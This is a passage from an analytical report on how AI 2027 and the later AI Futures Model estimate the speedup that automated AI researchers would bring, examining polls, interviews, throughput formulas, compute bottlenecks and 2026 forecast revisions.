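Kokotajlo and Lifland set the superhuman coder's multiplier without a survey. They assumed that coding would become about 100 times as fast, after accounting for the extra copies and for every copy being as good as the best coder. Coding would then take almost no time, so they estimated five effects on how much more research the company could get out of its chips.

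| Effect | Factor |
|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most important project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Using smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less computing power on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that all the copies share | 0.8 to 1 |

The biggest gain comes from concentrating chips. Suppose a company divides its chips equally among five teams. If it gave one team all of them today, that team might go only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote code. With almost instant coding, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one finished and go about five times as fast. The other four teams would have no chips, so the company gains only if the favoured project is worth more than the average one. To gain a factor of 1.5 to 3, managers would have to identify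 a project worth 1.5 to 3 times the average.

A simulation that multiplies the five factors gives 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. The range is this narrow because the simulation treats the errors as independent, so a guess too high for one factor tends to offset one too low for another. But the same forecasters made all the guesses, and they may have been too optimistic or too pessimistic throughout. Multiplying the low ends gives 1.9, and multiplying the high ends gives 18.

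Kokotajlo and Lifland also consider factors outside the simulation. A superhuman coder would help somewhat with choosing experiments and could build better training environments, both of which would raise the figure. But the time people spend thinking and planning might become a bottleneck sooner than they expect. They settled on 5, which they call just a guess.

### Three calculations for a superhuman AI researcher

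For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three calculations.

| Starting point | Calculation | Result | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own list of factors | the coder's 5 × seven further factors | 417 | 130 to 1,900 |
| The polls | 7 × 3 × 2.5 × a diversity penalty of about 0.5 | 26 | 8 to 139 |
| Forethought's interviews | 5 × 2 × 2.5 | 24 | 5 to 112 |

The list of factors extends the one for the coder. The largest additions are for research taste, which Kokotajlo and Lifland expected to improve because the AIs could put far more thought into each decision (a factor of 2 to 8) and would have better judgment (1.5 to 5). They set the result of 417 aside because it felt too high. That result also casts some doubt on the figure of 5, which comes from the same kind of list, and they mention it as a reason to lower that figure.

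Forethought's interviews offer some evidence that such lists produce estimates that are too high. The interviewees also estimated separate gains from bug-free experiments, better experimental design, smaller experiments and better use of resources. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied each person's estimates together, the geometric mean of the products (the average on a logarithmic scale) was 14, compared with about 5 for the direct answers. The gains overlap, since preventing bugs and planning better can save the same chip time. Most of the separate estimates also applied only to the experimental part of a project.

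But much of the gap comes from one person. Researcher 3's four gains in Forethought's list multiply to between 400 and 20,000, although the researcher put the overall speedup at 20. A list can leave out gains as well as count them twice. Researcher 5's gains multiply to about 1.5, half the overall speedup of 3 that this researcher gave for the first three years' worth of progress.

The calculation from the polls begins with a company whose employees all become 30 times as fast while its chips stay the same. For every hour a worker experiences, the company has a thirtieth of the computing power it had before, so the question about having less computing power applies directly. If research went at 22% of its normal speed with a thirtieth of the chips, workers 30 times as fast would make progress at about 7 times the normal rate (30 × 0.22).

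Kokotajlo and Lifland then estimate that having 30 times as many workers would triple progress, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6. They base this on thinking about what the extra workers could do, such as watching experiments as they run, checking each design for flaws, spending longer interpreting results, and pursuing research that needs few chips, like theory. Making all the workers as good as the best researcher multiplies progress by another 2.5, the factor from the skill poll. But copies of one model might share blind spots that a varied human staff would not, and their wild guess is that this multiplies progress by between about 0.25 and 0.95.

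The calculation from the interviews starts with an average speedup of about 5 for overall progress and doubles it to get a speedup of software progress. It then multiplies by 2.5, because the interviewees had imagined copies of ordinary employees and a superhuman AI researcher matches the best one. The result is about 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland trusted the results from the polls and the interviews more than the one from their list. They were surprised at how close those two results were, and chose 25.

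### Checking the calculation from the polls

Kokotajlo and Lifland derived the 22% from the Slack poll in two steps. They first lowered the poll's median for a tenfold cut from 0.6 to 0.4, because they thought researchers at leading companies depend more on computing power than the people who answered. They then used a power law to extend the result to a thirtyfold cut. Lowering the median is reasonable, but no poll shows how far to lower it. They also made a small arithmetic error, because their formula gives 26% instead of 22%.

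How one reads the handful of Slack answers makes a large difference to the final multiplier.

| Assumption about less computing power | Speed with a thirtieth of the chips | Progress with workers 30 times as fast | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polled 0.6, extended as a power law | 0.47 | 14 | 52 |
| Adjusted 0.4, extended as a power law | 0.26 | 7.8 | 29 |
| The figure they used | 0.22 | 7 | 26 |
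| A rigid project with 17% waiting time | 0.17 | 5 | 19 |

The last row uses the imaginary project that reproduces the Slack median for an increase. For a tenfold cut it gives 0.4, the same as their adjusted figure. A bottleneck could therefore justify their adjustment even if leading companies had no special needs. But the same bottleneck would make a thirtyfold cut worse than their power law implies.

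After making the estimate, the two forecasters remembered that AI does not need to sleep, so a copy that completes tasks 30 times as fast as a person might get through 60 or even 100 times as much in a day. Lifland would therefore raise the 7 to about 10, bringing the final multiplier to 37. Kokotajlo would keep it at 7, partly because the poll asked about a tenfold cut and he was reluctant to extrapolate even further from it.

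The tripling from extra workers is a guess, but it agrees with the AI Futures Project's later rule that 30 times as many coders are worth about as much as coders working 5.5 times as fast. Under the power law with 0.4, another 5.5-fold increase in speed would multiply progress by 2.8. Largely the same people made both estimates, so the agreement shows only that they are consistent.

### Why the agreement between 24 and 26 is weak evidence

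The results from the polls and the interviews both include the factor of 2.5 from the skill poll. Without it, both are about 10, so their agreement supports the rest of the arithmetic but not the 2.5. If the true factor were 1.25, the low end of Kokotajlo and Lifland's range, they would fall to 13 and 12 and still agree.

Only the calculation from the polls includes the diversity penalty. Forethought's interviewees imagined copies of every employee, which would preserve the variety of the staff, so no penalty was needed at that stage. But when Kokotajlo and Lifland replace those copies with ones as good as the best researcher, the company could lose that variety, as it could in the calculation from the polls. Applying the same penalty to the interviews would give about 12 instead of 24. Leaving it out of both would give 52 from the polls and 24 from the interviews. Either way, the results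 would differ by a factor of about two.

Doubling the interviewees' average also slightly overestimates the software speedup. An overall speedup of 5 corresponds to a software speedup of 9, not 10, which lowers the final multiplier to 22.5.

The choice of average has a larger effect. The interviewees' geometric mean is about 5 whether we use each person's answer for the period closest to three years or to ten. Their median is 3.3, which corresponds to 5.7 for software alone and a final multiplier of 14. Leaving out Researcher 3, who gave the estimate of 20, lowers the geometric mean to 3.5 and the final multiplier to 15.

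None of these changes would take the multiplier outside Kokotajlo and Lifland's 90% ranges, which start at 5 and 8 and extend past 100. For the answers they had, 25 is a fair middle value. But the two calculations could easily have come out at 12 and 50, so the closeness of the actual results is no reason to be more confident in 25 than those ranges justify.

### Extending the polls beyond the best human

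AI 2027 assigns multipliers of 250 and 2,000 to two later milestones. It gets both numbers by extending the results of the poll about the best and median researchers to AI that is better than any human.

Kokotajlo and Lifland define a "superintelligent AI researcher" as an AI that exceeds the company's best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median. They measure these gaps on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the gap means squaring the ratio. They use a ratio of 3.25, the poll result for research taste alone, because they expect engineering skill to matter less once AI does all the research. Squaring 3.25 gives roughly 10, and multiplying that by 25 gives 250.

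AI 2027 estimates that the step to artificial superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, is 1.25 times as large as the previous step. About 0.5 of that 1.25 is for becoming as good at other kinds of work as at AI research. At the same rate as before, this step would multiply the pace of progress by 10 to the power of 1.25, or about 18. Expecting diminishing returns, AI 2027 reduces this to 8, which raises the overall multiplier from 250 to 2,000.

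Squaring the ratio magnifies any error in the poll. With a ratio of 2 instead of 3.25, the multiplier for the superintelligent AI researcher would be 100, and with the 6.25 for all skills it would be almost 1,000. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a company's best researchers use computing power ten times as well as the median employee, which would give a multiplier of 2,500 by the same arithmetic. Yet Greenblatt thinks that AI 2027's multipliers are too high overall, and that it somewhat overestimates how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next.

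The extrapolation also assumes that each equal step in skill keeps multiplying progress by the same amount. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that researchers differ greatly even within a leading company, that companies pay the best ones very highly, and that the benefits of skill show no sign of levelling off near the top. They also think it would be a strange coincidence if the best people alive had already reached the limit. They guess that AI at the limits of intelligence could choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best humans.

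One of Forethought's interviewees thought there was much less room for improvement, because random variation in experimental results limits how much anyone can learn from past experiments about which direction to try next. The poll can't show whether this is right, because its respondents were comparing colleagues.

The LessWrong critic uses Amdahl's law instead, and objects that speedups in the thousands leave no room for tasks that AI does badly. Greenblatt replied that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition at least as good as people at the whole job and 30 times as fast, so no such tasks would remain. The critic conceded that they had misunderstood the milestones. The remaining dispute is over how far better judgment can make up for a limited supply of chips. Greenblatt thought that much better taste and flawless execution could make experiments more than 100 times as useful for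 the same computing power.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's later model still uses the comparison between the best and median researchers, but combines it with data on how quickly AI has moved through the human range of ability in other fields. The later model gives a lower chance of very fast progress.

Kokotajlo and Lifland call the compute polls informal and unscientific, but better than nothing. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. They also say they did not have time to include uncertainty about the multipliers, so the simulation uses exact values of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000.

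The forecast dates depend heavily on the starting multiplier. AI 2027 estimates that people alone would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, with an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years. In the AXRP interview, Lifland describes these human-only times as rougher than the multipliers, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. If the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 along the way, the 19 years shrink to about three and a half months. The polls give starting multipliers from 8 to 139. With the same tenfold rise, the step would take about 11 months at the low end and less than three weeks at the high end.

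## Fitting a model of research output to survey answers

Kokotajlo and Lifland got the AI 2027 multipliers by multiplying a few judgments together. This gives one number per milestone but none for the stages in between, when AI does only part of the coding. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 instead uses similar judgments in a formula for research output, which gives a speedup for any amount of coding labour and computing power. The forecasters then have to choose the formula's parameters rather than guess a multiplier for each milestone. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

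### From coding labour to software progress

The model works out the pace of software progress in four steps:

1. Add up the coding labour that people and AI supply across many kinds of coding task. Extra work on one kind of task makes up for only a little of a shortage in another.
2. Combine coding labour with experiment compute to get "experiment throughput", roughly how much experimental work the company gets done in a given time.
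3. Multiply throughput by research taste to get research effort.
4. Turn research effort into growth in software efficiency. The same effort brings less growth as the software improves.

Better software makes the AI more capable, so it can take over more coding tasks and choose experiments better, and the steps repeat.

For the second step, the forecasters use what economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

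X = (α·(C^ζ)^ρ + (1 − α)·(L^λ)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- X is experiment throughput, C is experiment compute and L is coding labour, each as a multiple of today's amount.
- λ (lambda) is the penalty for dividing work among many coders. The default of 0.5 gives the square-root rule described earlier.
- ζ (zeta) is a similar penalty for computing power. The default is 0.65, so ten times as many chips count as about 4.5 times as much.
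- α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the weight on computing power.
- ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can stand in for the other. The median estimate is −0.155.

A company could always replace chips with coders at the same rate if ρ were 1, while the scarcer input alone would determine research output if ρ were very negative. In the model, ρ is slightly below zero, so coders can replace chips fairly well at first and then less and less. Any negative ρ also limits how far adding coders can raise output, because as L grows, the labour term shrinks towards zero and X approaches α^(1/ρ).

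### Setting the parameters with hypothetical questions

Nobody can observe α or ρ directly, but a researcher can try to estimate S, the speed of research with unlimited coding labour and today's chips. Since S is the ceiling on research speed, α must equal S^ρ. For example, if S is 15, then α, the weight on computing power, is 0.66.

Research speed also has a ceiling in the opposite case, with unlimited experiment compute and today's coders. It equals (1 − α)^(1/ρ), or about 1,000 if the labour ceiling is 15. Judgments about the two ceilings therefore fix α and ρ. A judgment about how much losing 90% of the company's experiment compute would slow research then fixes ζ. With a labour ceiling of 15 and the default ζ, that loss slows research to 0.36 of its normal pace.

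This is lower than the median of 0.6 in the Slack poll, but close to the 0.4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland thought right for leading companies. The fit is worse for an increase in computing power. The same parameters imply that ten times as much would make research 2.6 times as fast, compared with 1.18 times in the Slack poll and roughly 1.7 times in the Twitter poll. With ρ so near zero, the formula behaves almost like a power law and can't reproduce the Slack respondents' belief that cutting computing power would slow research much more than adding it would speed research up. If they were right, the model overestimates how much research speeds up as companies buy more chips.

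The ceiling on coding labour is much less certain than the effect of a tenfold cut, which the forecasters took from polls of researchers. Their 90% interval for the ceiling runs from 2.0 to 201. The low end is close to the 1.67 given by Amdahl's law for instant coding in the imaginary ten-week project, where only the coding changed. To reach 201, researchers with unlimited coding labour would have to get far more out of the same chips, for example by designing much smaller experiments. Nobody has worked under such conditions, so the answer depends on how far a respondent thinks the research could be reorganised.

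### What 900 times as many coders would add

The table below shows how much the ceiling matters. Its values come from the formula, with the default values of ρ, λ and ζ and with research taste unchanged. The forecasters did not publish these results.

| Ceiling with unlimited coding labour | Weight on computing power | Speedup from 900 times as many coders | Speedup from 30 times as many coders, each 30 times as fast | Pace with a tenth of the computing power |
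|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 0.66 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 0.36 |
| 201 | 0.44 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 0.50 |

After the penalty for parallel work, 900 times as many coders count as 30 times the labour. If part of the increase comes from coders working faster, as in Forethought's scenario, the penalty applies only to the extra copies, and the total counts as about 164 times the labour.

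The two ends of the forecasters' interval differ by a factor of 100, but the speedups from 900 times as many coders differ by only about four, because the company stays far below the higher ceilings. With a ceiling of 15, reaching half of it would take about 360 million times as many coders as today. The question about unlimited labour is therefore about a situation that no company will come near, and the shape of the formula determines what the answer means for a realistic workforce. Forethought's question about 30 fast copies of each employee has the advantage of being directly about the relevant amount of labour.

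AI 2027's multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder falls within the table's range. The ceiling would have to be about 28 for 30 times as many coders working 30 times as fast to produce a speedup of 5. This calculation leaves out the superhuman coder's greater skill and its small contribution to choosing experiments.

### The gap between median and top researchers

In the December 2025 version, the median researcher has a research taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7, so the latter's experiments are worth 3.7 times as much. The forecasters assume that taste is lognormally distributed, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies taste by about 1.5.

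The forecasters have a small survey of 12 respondents that bears on this assumption. They used the answers to compare the gain per standard deviation of skill between the 90th percentile and the top with the gain per standard deviation between the median and the top. A ratio of 1 would mean that each standard deviation adds as much near the top as it does lower down. The median ratio was 1.01 if the respondents had a population of 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind. Both values fit the assumption well, though the forecasters say to treat the result with great caution.

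The survey only covers differences between people. Thomas Kwa, who later wrote a simpler version of the model for METR, pointed out that the same rule would make an AI nine standard deviations above the median about 50 times as good at choosing experiments, and had no idea whether this was right. The model includes an upper limit on taste, so the gains eventually taper off, but no respondent has seen where that limit is.

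Kwa also doubted how the model combines different people's tastes. It averages them over the staff, but the best researchers can set the direction for everyone else and so contribute more than an average would show. The forecasters had meant to replace the average with something better but ran out of time.

The size of the taste gap can determine whether AI progress keeps accelerating after full automation. In the median case, each doubling of software efficiency makes further progress harder, so research effort must rise by about 24% to maintain the growth rate. The same doubling improves the AI's taste by only about 19%. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the progress multiplier would take 20% longer than the last.

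If a top researcher were 5.3 times as good as a median one instead of 3.7, and everything else stayed the same, each doubling would take as long as the last instead of longer. With Greenblatt's guess of ten, each would take 18% less time than the one before. With 3.25, the result of Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier poll of eight friends, each would take 33% more. The forecast changes from slowing growth to an explosion within this range, and these values are hard to tell apart with a small survey.

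The forecast of takeoff, the period from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, is even more sensitive to how quickly AI's taste improves as its effective compute grows. The forecasters based this rate on AI's past progress in other fields, not on a survey. But an unfavourable value for any one of the taste gap, the labour ceiling or the effect of losing compute can lengthen takeoff to more than six and a half years, compared with five in the median simulation.

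### A simpler model without a ceiling

Kwa's other objection is that the forecasters estimated the throughput parameters by imagining human teams with far more computing power or coding labour. A superhuman AI researcher might learn to run each experiment with less computing power, or large numbers of AI workers might coordinate better than people do. In either case, the ceiling and the penalty for parallel work would be wrong for AI even if the answers were right about people. The forecasters agreed that AI workers should ideally have a penalty of their own.

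In February 2026, Kwa published a model with 8 parameters instead of 33, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. One reason was that a single guess in the larger model, about whether the difficulty of longer coding tasks levels off, could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa combines labour and computing power in a Cobb–Douglas function, which is what the constant-elasticity formula becomes when ρ is exactly zero:

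research output = (L/(1 − f))^a × C^z

Here L is human labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and C is computing power. The exponents a and z set the returns to each input. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so their labour is multiplied by 1/(1 − f), as in Amdahl's law. If AI does half of the tasks, human labour counts double.

Kwa's ranges put the exponent on labour between about 0.1 and 0.35, so 900 times the research labour would speed up research by a factor of 1.9 to 10.8. At the middle of the ranges, the factor would be 4.2, and each further tenfold increase in labour would multiply the pace by about 1.6, with no upper limit. The results for 900 times the labour overlap with those in the table above, so the lack of a limit makes little difference until labour grows much further.

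Lifland told Kwa that the forecasters had avoided the Cobb–Douglas function because it implies that infinite computing power with a fixed staff gives infinitely fast progress, which Lifland found implausible. Kwa wasn't convinced that it is, because developers with infinite computing power might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, and could then develop algorithms in months that would otherwise take people billions of years. The choice of formula doesn't affect Kwa's results much anyway, because effective labour relative to computing power changes only by a factor of 10 to 100 in the simulations.

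The second argument is stronger here because Kwa's model is meant to predict when AI will automate research. Computing power and labour both grow quickly before then, so the split between them affects the date only modestly. The results depend more on how fast discoveries get harder and on how much more capable AI must become to take over additional tasks. METR gives a median of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research and development. Most simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, even though Kwa assumes that AI never automates all of the work.

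During takeoff, however, an automated company's labour could grow much faster than its supply of chips. Kwa leaves that period out because the model does not treat research taste as a separate skill. The model's parameters also do not provide independent evidence about the speedup. Kwa calls the assumptions behind them educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the whole project.

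### How the new model changed the forecasts

With median parameters, the AI 2027 model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The AI Futures Model predicted one in December 2031, about five years later. The AI Futures Project attributes the difference to four changes.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on progress before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Counting experiment compute as an input | 1 year |
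| Slower expected growth in the company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Other new estimates, mostly about progress on coding tasks | 1 year |

The second row results directly from the throughput formula. The model of the years leading up to the superhuman coder previously treated labour as the only input to software progress. The first row comes partly from correcting the mistake about diminishing returns described earlier, and partly from lower multipliers for AI that is not yet a superhuman coder. The old model assumed that AI halfway to that milestone would bring half of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, which is a multiplier of about 2.2 when the full multiplier is 5. A bug made its intermediate multipliers even higher.

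The new model also predicts a slower takeoff. It gives a 38% chance that the step from a superhuman coder to superintelligence goes at least as fast as the AI 2027 model's median. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Counting research taste alone, doubling times shrink at least that quickly in only 17% of the new simulations. The forecast changed mainly because of the new estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste, and less because of the throughput formula.

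With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 43% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years, but Lifland's own estimate is 60%. Lifland's estimate is higher mainly because AI might also speed up chip production and the wider economy. A company with vast amounts of labour could also move to research that needs fewer experiments, which would make any ceiling estimated from the way people do research today less binding.

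### Revisions during 2026

The first revision did not change the throughput formula. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved the forecasts about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI was completing longer coding tasks sooner than expected. Kokotajlo also made minor changes to the takeoff parameters, which sped up the forecast slightly.

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) began to account for the time needed to train a new model before a company can benefit from better algorithms. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. They also revisited their estimates of research taste, using early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research, an AI research organisation. Lifland raised the ratio of top to median taste from 3.7 to 4, and the rate at which AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3. Halstead chose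 4.35 and 2.69, and Kokotajlo kept his values of 4 and 3.

These small adjustments bring the model close to the point where taste alone could sustain acceleration. With Lifland's two changes to the December median case, each doubling of the multiplier takes about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20%. Halstead's values would make each doubling faster than the one before. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists no new value for the unlimited-labour ceiling or for the effect of losing compute, so the evaluation improved the evidence on taste but left the throughput parameters as uncertain as before.

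A larger surprise came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

The throughput formula helps show why this was unexpected. If computing power accounts for half of progress, an overall speedup of 1.7 requires software to improve 2.4 times as fast. With a ceiling of 15, achieving this through coding labour alone would require the equivalent of about 390 times as many coders. With a ceiling of 201, it would require 27 times as many, and with a ceiling of 2, no number would be enough. So if the estimate of 1.7 is right, either AI was already helping considerably to choose experiments,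 or the formula underestimates what extra coding can do.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but could not reach a firm conclusion. For a new forecast, they kept the existing parameter ranges and selected the simulations that matched the estimated speedup. In the median simulation of these, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026, which supports the first explanation. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date was later when they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in those simulations than in most that match only the November figure. Both forecasts come from parameter combinations that the group had considered unlikely three months earlier.

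METR's assessment also bears on low estimates of the ceiling. Tom Davidson, one of Forethought's interviewers, thinks that a speedup of about 2 from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that computing power limits research. But Davidson's view of such limits changed only slightly in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), because a shortage of computing power could still slow research once labour has grown further.

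## Thought experiments and data on whether computing power limits the gain

Researchers who expect a modest speedup usually say that experiments need computing power, which extra workers can't replace. Nobody has tested this by giving a company hundreds of times as much research labour, so the available evidence is indirect. It comes from imagining a company that loses labour and from records of how AI companies have divided their money between staff and chips.

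### A company with far less labour

In May 2025, Greenblatt and Lifland compared three imaginary companies in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. Greenblatt wrote most of the post.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | all at the level of today's median | a normal mixture | all at the level of the world's 100 best |
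| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

Working times are given as the staff experience them. AutomatedCorp stands for a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they fit 50 years of work into one calendar year. SlowCorp's employees are so slow that they fit only a week of work into the same year. The number of H100s (Nvidia chips used for AI) changes with the working time to keep total computation equal, so the companies differ only in their labour.

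Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If so, losing that much labour would make algorithmic progress at least ten times slower. AutomatedCorp's labour advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp. Greenblatt argues that, unless today's amount of labour happens to be special, this advantage should make progress at least about ten times faster, with a best guess of 20 times. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would nearly keep up with NormalCorp should expect little speedup from automation.

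AutomatedCorp is roughly a company at AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher milestone, so its multiplier of 20 is comparable to that scenario's 25. Forethought's scenario, with 30 fast copies of ordinary employees, should bring a smaller speedup. In AI 2027's arithmetic, replacing a normal mixture of staff with all-median staff slows progress by a factor of 2.5. If SlowCorp's progress were ten times slower, staff quality would then account for a factor of 2.5, and speed and numbers for only a factor of 4. By symmetry, Forethought's copies would speed up progress about fourfold, since their speed and numbers increase labour by about as much as SlowCorp's reduce it.

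To remove some side effects of the set-up, Greenblatt asks readers to assume that AutomatedCorp cannot let a training run go on for years and that SlowCorp is not harmed by having to fit its training into a week. Greenblatt also assumes that AutomatedCorp has solved the problem of its AI researchers all having the same blind spots.

### Reasons the two steps might differ

The penalty for parallel work may grow with the size of the workforce, so adding workers should help less than removing them hurts. Greenblatt allows for this by making SlowCorp's staff one-fifth the size of NormalCorp's, but AutomatedCorp's 50 times as large. If output grows with the number of workers to the power 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp, and 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp, it roughly triples at each step.

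In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one reader still thought a speedup of 10 more likely than 20, because a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Someone replied that even with an exponent of 0.4 on the number of workers, about the harshest penalty they had heard of, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to working five times as fast. Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from its workers being 50 times faster, and the objection doesn't apply to that.

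Greenblatt concedes more on two other points. People lose time getting started and switching tasks, so having a week instead of a year probably hurts more than having 50 years instead of one helps. SlowCorp also loses all its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp adds thousands more to the ones NormalCorp already has. If a few exceptional people set the direction for everyone, losing them would hurt far more than adding others would help. Greenblatt describes a more symmetric version, in which AutomatedCorp's best researchers are as far above today's best as today's best are above the median, but avoids it because it is harder to imagine. The objection therefore still applies to the version Greenblatt asks readers to judge.

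Another objection, from economics, is that a company presumably hires staff and buys chips until an extra dollar spent on either brings the same benefit. From that balance, a large cut in either could hurt even if a large increase would not help. Greenblatt's example is a wheat farmer, who would harvest much less with a hundredth of the water but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. Greenblatt doubts that AI research is like this, because its computing power has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and labour has remained useful throughout. Companies also can't buy much faster employees at any price, so today's labour is not at a natural optimum.

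A commenter answered that computing power grew gradually and the field adapted to it, whereas SlowCorp would suddenly have 625,000 chips for each researcher. The commenter could not think what a researcher would do with them. In this view, SlowCorp is slowed both by a lack of labour and by methods designed for a different ratio of people to chips, and automation reverses only the lack of labour. A fairer comparison would use a SlowCorp whose whole field had always worked under these conditions. Its training runs might be spread over far more chips and finish in a day, and automatic searches might do much of what researchers now do by hand. The commenter had no idea how fast AI would progress in such a world.

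Greenblatt's post contains a similar idea. It imagines aliens who are 50 times slower than people, have researchers only as good as our median, and own as many chips as we do. If the aliens wondered whether faster researchers would help them, they could make any general argument that we can make that labour has just stopped being useful. They would be wrong, so people should be suspicious of the same argument. This is a good reason not to assume that returns to labour run out at exactly the human level. But the aliens have had time to adapt, so the commenter's difficulty applies here too, because nobody has a reliable intuition about how much slower their research progress would be than ours.

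### How much depends on symmetry

The formula in the later AI Futures Model, which Lifland helped to build, shows what happens when the two steps are not symmetric. With Greenblatt's allowance for larger workforces, each step changes labour by a factor of about 155. The table applies that change to the formula, ignoring differences in staff quality. The results are only a rough guide because the model counts only coding labour here.

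| Ceiling with unlimited labour | SlowCorp is slower by a factor of | AutomatedCorp is faster by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 9 | 3.8 |
| 201 | 27 | 10 |

With a ceiling of 15, SlowCorp is about as slow as Greenblatt guesses, but AutomatedCorp is less than four times as fast as NormalCorp. Someone can therefore accept the tenfold loss and reject the tenfold gain without contradicting themselves. The steps are equal only if the formula has no ceiling, and the two sides disagree about whether there is one.

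The comparison is more useful against very low ceilings. Someone who thinks unlimited labour would only double the pace of research has to believe that a company with 155 times less labour would keep almost half its present pace. Many people who find a ceiling of 2 reasonable in the abstract would probably reconsider after seeing this implication.

The comparison checks beliefs against each other but adds almost no observations of AI research. Its key input is a guess about a company that nobody has seen. Forethought lists the idea among methods for estimating the initial speedup, but takes only "big multiplier" from it and no number. The Slack poll about computing power is another reason for caution, because respondents expected to lose much more from a cut than they would gain from an increase. If people judge labour the same way, starting from a loss will produce a higher estimate than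 asking about the gain directly, even though they have learned nothing new about AI.

### Near-frontier experiments

Greenblatt's point about the ten-million-fold growth depends on computing power itself being the scarce input. In the comments, Davidson objected that sceptics could instead have in mind the number of near-frontier experiments, those not much smaller than the largest training runs. A company's supply of these depends on its research computing power divided by the size of its largest runs. Both have grown greatly, so the supply may hardly have changed. The history since AlexNet would then be weak evidence of what happens when labour grows and the supply of such experiments does not.

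Greenblatt replied, with low confidence, that this requires small experiments to become nearly useless as guides to large models. A company could also design for a training run a thousand times smaller than the largest it could do, and try out many more ideas near that size. Greenblatt estimates that this would set the company back a bit over four years of algorithmic progress, which it would make up in under three months at 20 times the normal pace.

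Davidson thought this strategy plausible but questioned whether small models could have led researchers to tool use or to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. One of Forethought's interviewees had the same doubt about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another commenter, who had no inside knowledge, guessed that companies usually test a new training method within a factor of 100 of the final scale, since many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. Developers still use transformers and other methods that researchers found at much smaller scales, which counts against the strongest form of this view, since it implies that past discoveries would be worthless for future, larger models.

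Davidson was explaining the sceptics' position, which he does not fully share. His *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that if the sceptics were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, but progress has not slowed. This is some evidence that the growing number of researchers has made up for having fewer experiments. It is weaker evidence about any one company, because a leading developer can keep its number of near-frontier experiments steady by buying chips as fast as it enlarges its models.

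Forethought also points out that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments on models of a given ability. That could loosen the limit as an automated company makes progress, but it does not raise the speedup on the first day.

The discussion also identified a difference between having too few workers and having too few chips. A company with many chips and few people can let computers search through huge numbers of designs, much as evolution produced brains without any researchers. Davidson was not sure what a company with many workers and few chips could do instead. In the extreme case described in Forethought's note, enough AI workers could replace an experiment by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson does not think this is feasible and mentions it only to show that labour can in principle replace chips completely.

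### What company spending shows

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more chips per worker. With a fixed supply of chips, adding labour can raise output without limit if σ is above 1 (labour and chips are substitutes), but only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1 (they are complements). The ρ in the AI Futures Model's formula equals 1 − 1/σ.

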